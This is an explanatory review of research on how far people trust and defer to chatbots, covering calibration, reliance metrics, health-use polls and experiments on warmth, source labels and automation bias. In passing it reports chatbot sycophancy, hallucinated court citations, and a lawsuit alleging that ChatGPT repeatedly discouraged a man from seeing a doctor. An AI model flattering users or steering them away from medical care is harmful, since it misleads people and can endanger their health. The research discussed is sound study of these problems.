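# Trust in chatbots: why people defer to conversational AI and how well their trust matches its reliability

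## What does it mean to trust a chatbot the right amount?

Researchers who study trust in chatbots examine why people accept answers from conversational programs such as ChatGPT, when they act on those answers, and how well their trust matches the programs' reliability. The subject grew out of older work on autopilots and factory controllers, and it now concerns many people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least weekly and that one in four queries was a request for information.

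*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot when applications to a public programme close. The chatbot replies that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Friday, but it doesn't show the notice or link to it. The applicant can ask where the notice gives that date, object that a friend heard Monday, or plan for Friday. If they cannot find the notice themselves, how much should they rely on the Friday date?

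Some users trust chatbots less when more is at stake. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria about ChatGPT. One respondent trusted the information fully when a mistake would not matter, and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. Another relied heavily on the answers for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust them on important matters outside their own knowledge. These habits are sensible, but they confuse the chance that an answer is right with the certainty a person needs before acting on it. The chance that Friday is the true deadline is the same whether the grant is worth fifty euros or fifty thousand, but an applicant needs that chance to be higher before relying on the answer for the larger grant.

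A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. No step in this process checks whether the answer is true. A model trained on many application notices, but not the one a user asks about, can write "Applications close Friday" or "Applications close Monday" with equal fluency. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. Ryser and colleagues list its causes as flawed training data, a mismatch between the training objective and what users expect, and the way the software selects words. They also cite theoretical work showing that no model can be factually right on every possible input. Many chatbots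 now search the web before answering, which helps, but Yazan and colleagues point to evidence that wrong answers persist even then. Users cannot check everything either, because nearly 90% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain some claim worth checking.

### Trust, reliance and deference

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that long predates today's chatbots. It defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust in a chatbot is the expectation that its answer is correct or its advice good, while reliance is the behaviour of adopting the answer or acting on the advice. The review links trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs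 about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. Self-reported reliance is also only loosely related to behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed an AI system's recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Survey answers expressing distrust of chatbots are therefore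 weak evidence that people ignore what chatbots tell them.

Deference is narrower than reliance. A person defers when they adopt an answer because the source gave it, instead of judging the matter themselves. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a child who has only ever seen big dogs and takes a very small one for a rat. An AI system labels the animal a dog and highlights the part of the picture that led to the label. The child looks again, recognises a dog's face and changes their mind. The child relied on the AI but did not defer to it, because they still used their own judgement. The applicant who cannot see the notice can do little but defer. A source has epistemic authority when people take its word as a reason to believe something. In the deadline case, the phrase "official notice" makes a sentence that the chatbot composed appear to have the agency's authority.

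People defer to pharmacists and railway timetables every day, and there is nothing wrong with that. Problems arise when they accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how operators work with automated equipment, called these failures misuse and disuse, terms that are still used. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. A fourth term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a task without regard for the people left to supervise it, so users are not solely to blame for bad reliance. Lee and See describe a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship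 ran aground. They also describe disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Overreliance means following a chatbot when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* overrelied on an AI system when they submitted judicial decisions it had invented, and a federal court sanctioned them. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself.

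### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. For a chatbot, user calibration is the match between how often a user expects it to be right and how often it is right. A user who expects a chatbot to answer eight questions in ten correctly is perfectly calibrated if it does.

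A model's calibration is separate from whether users trust it the right amount. Model confidence is the probability that a model assigns internally to its answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability are correct. Users normally see only the wording of a reply, not these probabilities. The wording may include a hedge, a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" that signals uncertainty. But even a perfectly calibrated model could produce replies that all sound equally certain. According to research that Ryser and colleagues review, a confident tone can lead users to overestimate how reliable the answers are.

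User calibration is also an average, so a user can be well calibrated even if each of their individual judgements is useless. The calibrated user above may have no idea which two of the ten answers are wrong. Discrimination is the ability to tell a chatbot's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Suppose a second user of the same chatbot gives each correct answer a 70% chance of being right and each wrong answer a 20% chance. This user is poorly calibrated, because on average they expect the chatbot to be right 60% of the time when the true figure is 80%. But they will make better decisions than the first user because their discrimination is perfect.

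Lee and See define resolution as how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in a system's capability, and specificity as how far that trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot as much to recall a drug dose as to shorten an email shows low specificity, however much they trust it overall.

### One hundred questions

For example, suppose a user and a chatbot each answer the same 100 two-option questions. The user alone gets 50 right, no better than guessing, and the chatbot gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the chatbot does equally well on the questions the user gets right and the ones the user gets wrong.

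| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 40 | 10 |
| User wrong | 40 | 10 |

A user who always defers scores 80. One who never defers scores 50. They disagree with the chatbot on 50 questions, the 40 that only the chatbot gets right and the 10 that only the user gets right, and a user who picked the better answer every time they disagreed would score 90. The remaining 10 are out of reach because both parties hold the same wrong answer and nothing prompts a second look. (A user who could spot those shared errors as well would reach 100, since with two options the other one must be correct.)

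Trust can match a chatbot's reliability on average and still produce worse results than blind deference. Suppose a user knows that the chatbot is right 80% of the time and so follows it in a random 80% of disagreements. The chatbot is also right in 80% of the disagreements, so the user's rate of deference matches its reliability. The user keeps the 40 questions that both get right, gains 80% of the 40 that only the chatbot gets right (32), and keeps 20% of the 10 that only the user gets right (2). The total is 74 correct answers, six fewer than the user would have had by always following the chatbot.

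Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general case. They count all advice, including advice the person already agreed with, and treat rejecting a recommendation as choosing the opposite answer. If the advice is 70% accurate and a person follows a random 70% of it, they correctly follow 49 recommendations in 100 and correctly reject 9, for an accuracy of 58%. If they instead choose which 70% to follow, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on how well they choose. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad can never expect to be more accurate than the AI alone.

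This means that, in the example, a user whose trust matches the chatbot's average reliability, but who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, does best by deferring every time. Whether the user could do better depends on the kind of errors the chatbot makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic errors, which have one. If all of a system's errors are random and it outperforms the person, always deferring is the right policy. Judging case by case helps only when the person can recognise some of the errors, and a fluent false answer offers few clues in its wording.

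The best possible score also depends on the assumption that the user's and the chatbot's errors are independent. It would drop to 80 if the user also missed all 20 questions the chatbot gets wrong, and rise to 100 if the two never missed the same question. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit, pushes the score towards the lower end of that range, because a chatbot that repeats the user's mistake removes the disagreement that might have exposed it.

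### Measuring reliance

Most experiments use the judge-advisor framework, a procedure borrowed from older research on human advice. A participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The simplest measure is the switching rate, or switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times participants switched to the system's answer, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. Other papers divide by the total number of decisions. In the 100-question example, the first formula gives the random follower a rate of 80% and the second gives 40%, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing figures from different experiments.

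For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. It is the change in a person's answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the AI's. If someone guesses that a meal contains 400 calories, the chatbot estimates 600, and they settle on 500, the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means they kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the chatbot's.

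Both measures capture how much people rely on advice and leave out whether the advice deserved it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore propose a pair of rates:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person is first right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

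Overreliance lowers relative self-reliance, and underreliance lowers relative AI reliance. Applied to the example, the rates separate users whom the switching rate lumps together.

| Policy when the user disagrees with the chatbot | Switching rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Follow a random 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 74 |
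| Always defer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Perfect discrimination | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90 |

The random follower and the perfect discriminator switch answers equally often, but their scores differ by 16 points. The score is 40, plus 40 times relative AI reliance, plus 10 times relative self-reliance. When the chatbot is this much more accurate than the user, relying on it too little lowers the score more than relying on it too much. Even a user who never accepts a wrong answer from it must accept more than 75% of its valid corrections to outscore a user who always defers.

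Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because it is then unclear whose judgement produced the final answer. An older and still common approach includes these cases and counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Under this approach, the user who never defers has an overreliance rate of 50%, because their own answer matches the chatbot's on 10 of its 20 errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third.

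The paired rates can also be misread. Schemmer and colleagues measured them in a study of 200 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a text classifier rather than a chatbot, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its labels were wrong. Without explanations, participants accepted 29.6% of valid corrections (relative AI reliance) and kept 71.9% of their correct answers when the classifier wrongly disagreed (relative self-reliance). The researchers take the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because participants gave up the other 28.1% of their correct answers, almost the same rate at which they accepted valid corrections. They apparently switched in about three disagreements out of ten, whether or not the classifier was right. When the classifier highlighted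 the words behind its labels, participants accepted 38.9% of valid corrections and gave up 30.5% of their correct answers. This suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, though the rise in accepted corrections was only borderline significant. Average trust scores barely differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

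A score that combines accepting correct advice with rejecting wrong advice can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

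Researchers also define success in different ways. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, which means scoring above 80 in the 100-question example. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a more demanding benchmark, the best result anyone could reach by combining the information in the person's prediction and the AI's recommendation.

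All of this assumes that people have their own answer before they ask. Participants in experiments usually do: 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a first answer. The applicant asked because they had no date in mind, so neither of the paired rates can be computed for them. They may also never get ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the conversation that shows whether the answer was correct. If they apply on Wednesday and the agency accepts the form, they still do not know whether Friday was the deadline. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines personal and moral advice, for which there may be no single correct answer to score reliance against.

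## Do people defer to chatbots more than to human advisers?

In polls, Americans say they trust doctors and nurses more than chatbots. In experiments, people also rate the same advice lower when they believe it came from an AI. But experiments that record what people do with advice have mixed results, and in some, participants gave a machine's advice more weight than other people's. Much of the recent work concerns health, where the obvious alternative to a chatbot is a human.

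### What people tell pollsters

In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The older question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so current use has probably risen by more than 18 percentage points.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report from the same June survey of 3,488 adults that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had sought health information or advice from AI in the past year. In a larger poll in May, KFF (2026)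 found that 29% do so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew and KFF recruit most of their respondents at random, so these figures are much better evidence than the surveys of volunteers that companies commission to promote a product.

*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, in which 22% of adults said they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes and another 18% said they rarely do. In total, 40% ever use chatbots for this. The difference between 22% and 34% therefore comes from the questions and is not evidence of growth.

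Far more people still consult professionals than chatbots. In the October survey, 85% got health information from doctors and other providers at least sometimes, and many people use a chatbot in addition to a doctor. Among those who told KFF they had used AI for health questions, 58% of those asking about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those asking about mental health. The rest did not necessarily defer to the chatbot, since a symptom may have cleared up or the question may have been trivial. Some had no human adviser to turn to. About one in five users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's report on a poll by Gallup and West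 Health, estimates that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI.

The polls appear to disagree about how far these users trust what they read.

| Poll | What it asked people who use AI for health | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | How accurate is the information? | 18% extremely or very, 58% somewhat, 23% not too or not at all |
| KFF | Do you trust AI tools to provide reliable health information? | 69% a great deal or a fair amount |
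| Raynes and Maese | Do you trust or distrust the accuracy of the information? | 4% strongly trust |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | How helpful is the information? | 47% extremely or very, 48% somewhat, 5% not too or not at all |

Most of the disagreement between these surveys comes from their answer options. If Pew's "somewhat accurate" counts as trust, 76% of chatbot users trust the information, close to KFF's 69%. Gallup's 4% counts only people who chose the top answer on a five-point scale that also includes "somewhat trust". Users commonly have moderate trust in chatbots but rarely strong trust.

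People trust human professionals much more than chatbots. Of the people who get health information from providers, 65% call it extremely or very accurate, compared with 18% of those who get it from chatbots. These ratings come only from each source's own users, and people who think little of chatbots tend not to use them. In KFF's poll, only 18% of those who had not used AI for physical health trusted it for health information. A poll that asked everyone to rate both sources would probably find a wider gap.

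Frequent users also trust chatbots more. Among people who often get health information from chatbots, 45% call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more, and a single survey can't establish which. Regular users are also more confident in their own judgement. In KFF's May poll, 69% of monthly users felt they could tell whether health information from AI was true, compared with 51% of everyone else. The poll didn't test this ability, which the last section called discrimination.

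Some people consult chatbots despite distrusting them. About three in ten people in KFF's survey who had asked AI about health did not trust it even a fair amount on the subject. One explanation is convenience, which 48% of chatbot users in Pew's October survey rated highly. Similarly, adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, but about half of them told Pew that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness. The critics and the users may be different young people. These polls measure use, and a person can ask a chatbot a question and ignore the answer.

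### The same advice under different names

Researchers isolate the effect of the source by keeping the advice fixed and changing only the stated adviser. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) did this in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a study of 1,502 US adults conducted in July 2025. Each participant read fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. A random third read advice attributed to Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse answering through an online patient portal, another third read advice attributed to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest read advice attributed to ChatGPT.

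Participants read about a person trying to lower their cholesterol, a person with chest discomfort, and a person deciding whether to freeze her eggs. In the first two cases, the researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For the chest discomfort, some participants read advice to seek emergency care at once, while others read that a heart attack was unlikely in the circumstances and read advice to treat acid reflux. All of the advice was medically accurate.

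| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The human nurse scored highest on every measure, and the AI nurse's specialist label gave it no reliable advantage over the other AI source. The human nurse's lead over the AI nurse fell from 10% of the scale's range for credibility to about 5% for whether the patient should take the advice. On that second question, the content mattered more than the source. Expected advice scored 0.28 points higher than surprising advice (3.40 versus 3.12), while the human label added about 0.15. Surprising advice lowered scores more for chest pain than for diet, and by about the same amount whoever gave it.

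The AI sources also did not seem less politically biased than the nurse in the egg-freezing case, as the researchers had predicted they would. Participants who were sceptical of doctors and confident about managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did, but the correlation was weak (0.18). They also rated the human nurse as less competent, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, quotes Landrum describing the finding as exploratory and in need of replication.

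This design supports only the conclusion that knowing advice comes from an AI rather than a nurse makes people rate it somewhat lower. Participants judged what a fictional patient should do, without talking to a chatbot or following any advice themselves. Because all the advice was sound, the experiment can't show whether people accept mistakes more readily from a nurse or from a chatbot. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source, so the results describe only people who had noticed the label.

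In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) presented identical answers to medical questions as the work of a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them, when told an AI was involved. This was true even when the AI had supposedly worked with a doctor, so the absence of a human doesn't fully explain the lower ratings.

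Other work finds resistance to doctors who use AI. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, ran a randomised online experiment with 1,762 people and concluded that patients still prefer human-only expertise, whatever their politics or background. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey reported by Medical Economics, 63% of people found AI search summaries at least somewhat reliable, but many were uneasy about their own doctor using such tools. Some people seem to accept AI when they consult it themselves but object to their doctor using it.

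One explanation for the lower ratings is uniqueness neglect, a term Chiara Longoni and her colleagues use for the belief that a standardised system cannot account for what is distinctive about a particular patient. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* cites this explanation and adds that patients accept AI less readily than they accept doctors, even when the two perform equally well.

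### Weighing and choosing advice

Two older experiments on how people use a machine's advice introduced a pair of opposing terms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Algorithm aversion, in this sense, means that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it err, and lose more than they would in a human who made the same or larger errors.

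Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people making numerical estimates moved further towards the same number when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It disappeared among professional forecasters, who discounted the advice and became less accurate as a result.

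The two findings are compatible because participants in the first study lost faith in a model after seeing its errors, while those in the second hadn't seen any errors. Chatbot users often haven't either. Like the applicant with the Friday deadline, they may never learn whether an answer was right, so a false answer may not reduce their trust in the chatbot. This is an inference from experiments on forecasting tools, which gave people numbers rather than conversation, and people might react differently to chatbots.

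Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested whether people would follow AI advice when they had reason not to. Participants made decisions with money at stake and could check the advice against other information. Knowing that an AI had produced the advice was enough to make people follow it even when it contradicted both that information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off, and it also harmed other people. This is a clear case of deference. The AI label made people more willing to follow advice, contrary to what the medical label experiments would suggest.

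### When the AI contradicts the doctor

People increasingly get advice on the same problem from both a chatbot and a professional, and the two may disagree. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's second opinion changes people's view of a doctor. They gave 135 US adults a short online therapy session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

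When CareBot disagreed, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain and trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. (Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract is the better guide.) According to the release, the effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, and disagreement raised uncertainty most among people who see machines as more accurate and objective than humans.

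The finding suggests that people treat an AI as having some authority, because its objection was enough to make them doubt a doctor. But the second opinion always came from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a human colleague's objection would have raised less doubt. Any competent second opinion that contradicts the first should make a sensible patient less certain. The study had 135 participants and the doctor was also a language model, so it is better evidence that disagreement raises doubt than of how much doubt it would raise in a clinic.

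A chatbot can have a similar influence when it agrees with a doctor. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, most participants said AI had strengthened or at least maintained their trust in doctors. One had suspected a virus was causing their persistent stomach pain. Both the AI and the doctor pointed to recent eating habits, and the participant became more willing to accept the doctor's diagnosis. By using the chatbot to check the doctor, the patient gave it considerable authority, even though the doctor's view prevailed.

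In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a Florida pastor alleges that he followed ChatGPT's advice over that of the people around him, who urged him to go to hospital. According to Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, he says that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. He stayed at home, and in July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. These are one side's allegations, and a single case can't show how often people trust a chatbot over their family or doctor.

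### Why the results differ

The studies compare AI with different kinds of people. Landrum and colleagues compared it with a licensed nurse and Reis and colleagues with a doctor, while the human advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments came from ordinary people with no special expertise. Someone can reasonably trust a machine more than a stranger but less than a nurse.

Label experiments hold the text constant to measure the effect of the label, so they also rule out writing a better answer, one of the main ways a chatbot could persuade people. A chatbot and a doctor would answer the same question differently. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* contrasts two earlier studies. In one, people who did not know the source rated answers from AI and doctors similarly. In the other, people who saw labels on identical answers preferred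 those attributed to a doctor.

Suppose that readers who don't know the source rate a chatbot's answer 0.6 points above a doctor's on a five-point scale, perhaps because it is fuller and clearer. If labelling the answer as AI then lowers its rating by 0.4 points, as it did for the AI nurse in Landrum and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's answer still rates 0.2 points higher. An experiment that varied only the label would correctly show that people mark AI down, even though they would prefer the chatbot's answer when comparing real, labelled ones. A chatbot's text can also persuade people when it is wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which an AI tool explained its skin diagnoses to nearly 800 people. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust a diagnosis whether or not it was correct.

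People may trust a chatbot less than a human adviser and still rely on it at least as much. Someone who rates their trust in a chatbot's advice 3 out of 5 and in a nurse's 4 may act on the chatbot's if it is midnight and no nurse is available. The polls show that many people trust a doctor more but can reach a chatbot sooner. For a minor symptom, moderate trust may be enough to act on.

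## Why does a chatbot come across as an authority?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people act on a chatbot's advice even when they would rate a nurse's advice higher. Conversation may lead them to treat a program as a person. They may also believe that machines are more objective than people, want to save effort, or mistake good writing for expertise. These explanations can all be true, and few experiments separate them.

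### Treating a program as a person

The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, a conversational program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966) explained that the program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply. A template for "I am" would turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", regardless of what the words after "I am" meant. If ELIZA found no keyword, it produced an empty remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

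The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly rephrases a patient's words as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose and credits the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum gave a similar example of a psychiatrist who asks about San Francisco's fishing fleet.

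In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) described how his secretary asked to try ELIZA, a program she had long watched him work on. She knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, many users confided in ELIZA and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing.

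In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people treat computers as social actors, applying social rules out of habit to anything that gives off social cues, such as language, without believing it is a person. In one experiment they reviewed, people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked. In another, people thought more highly of programmes they watched on a television set labelled as a specialist in that kind of programme. If a machine that gives advice triggers the habits people have with human advisers, those habits could include deference.

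ELIZA is weak evidence for that last step. It asked questions and made almost no factual claims, so the secretary's request shows that she wanted privacy, but not whether she would have believed what the program told her. The instructions also told users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse if they stopped pretending. Weizenbaum thought that users would excuse odd replies only up to a point, after which their whole image of the program might collapse. In a 1966 passage quoted in *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, he wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, but he was more tentative about credibility, adding "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". The television result has also not clearly carried over to chatbots. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment,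 calling the source an "AI nurse" gave it no reliable advantage over ChatGPT.

### Warmth

If people respond socially to chatbots, a friendlier one should be more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer appeared on the page from the start, and it was right for three questions and wrong for three. For example, it said that Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Some participants saw a neutral reply, while others saw the same content with emojis, emotional language, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they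 opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose its answer (p = 0.030). It had no detectable effect on whether they checked the answer or on how many questions they got right. The researchers conclude that warmth makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's errors when other sources contradict it. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The results fit a simpler explanation, that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. They don't show that warmth has a greater effect when the chatbot is wrong.

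The experiment may also understate the effect, because participants already rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the friendly one). Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

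### The belief that machines are objective

A chatbot might also seem authoritative because it is not a person. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machine output is accurate and free of personal bias. Someone who believes this has a reason to prefer a chatbot to a doctor who may be tired, hurried or prejudiced.

Two experiments from the last section support the idea. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck found that knowing advice came from an AI was enough to make people follow it against their own assessment. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' study, an AI's objection to a doctor's recommendation created the most uncertainty among people who saw machines as more accurate and objective than humans. Neither result proves that the belief caused the behaviour. For example, people may follow an AI because they expect it to have seen more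 data, whether or not they think it is objective.

In Landrum and colleagues' egg-freezing case, readers did not see the AI sources as less politically biased than the nurse, which counts against the idea that people believe machines are less biased than humans. This belief may be stronger for numerical tasks than for personal ones, where people trust machines less because they expect them to overlook individual circumstances ("uniqueness neglect").

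The rule of thumb makes sense for a calculator, which gives the same correct sum every time, but less so for a chatbot, which can give two different answers to the same question.

### Saving effort

The usual explanation of automation bias is that checking an answer takes work, and the work seems unnecessary when the machine is usually right. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. A patient makes an omission error if a chatbot's reply leaves out a dangerous drug interaction and they look no further, and a commission error if they take a wrong dose because the chatbot recommended it.

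Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that chatbots can lead people into cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, so that it replaces their own reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Three experiments with 1,372 people in total tested the idea. Participants solved seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random,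 with a short explanation each time.

| Experiment and condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or bonus | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Participants opened the chat for a little over half the puzzles, and these figures cover only those puzzles. Across all the experiments, they followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. They rejected 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still solved the puzzle incorrectly. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

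The rate of 73.2% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and then saw the chatbot agree counts as having surrendered. The researchers collected no first answers, so they cannot identify these cases. They also could not observe whether a participant had stopped thinking, which is what surrender means, so they inferred it from the final answer.

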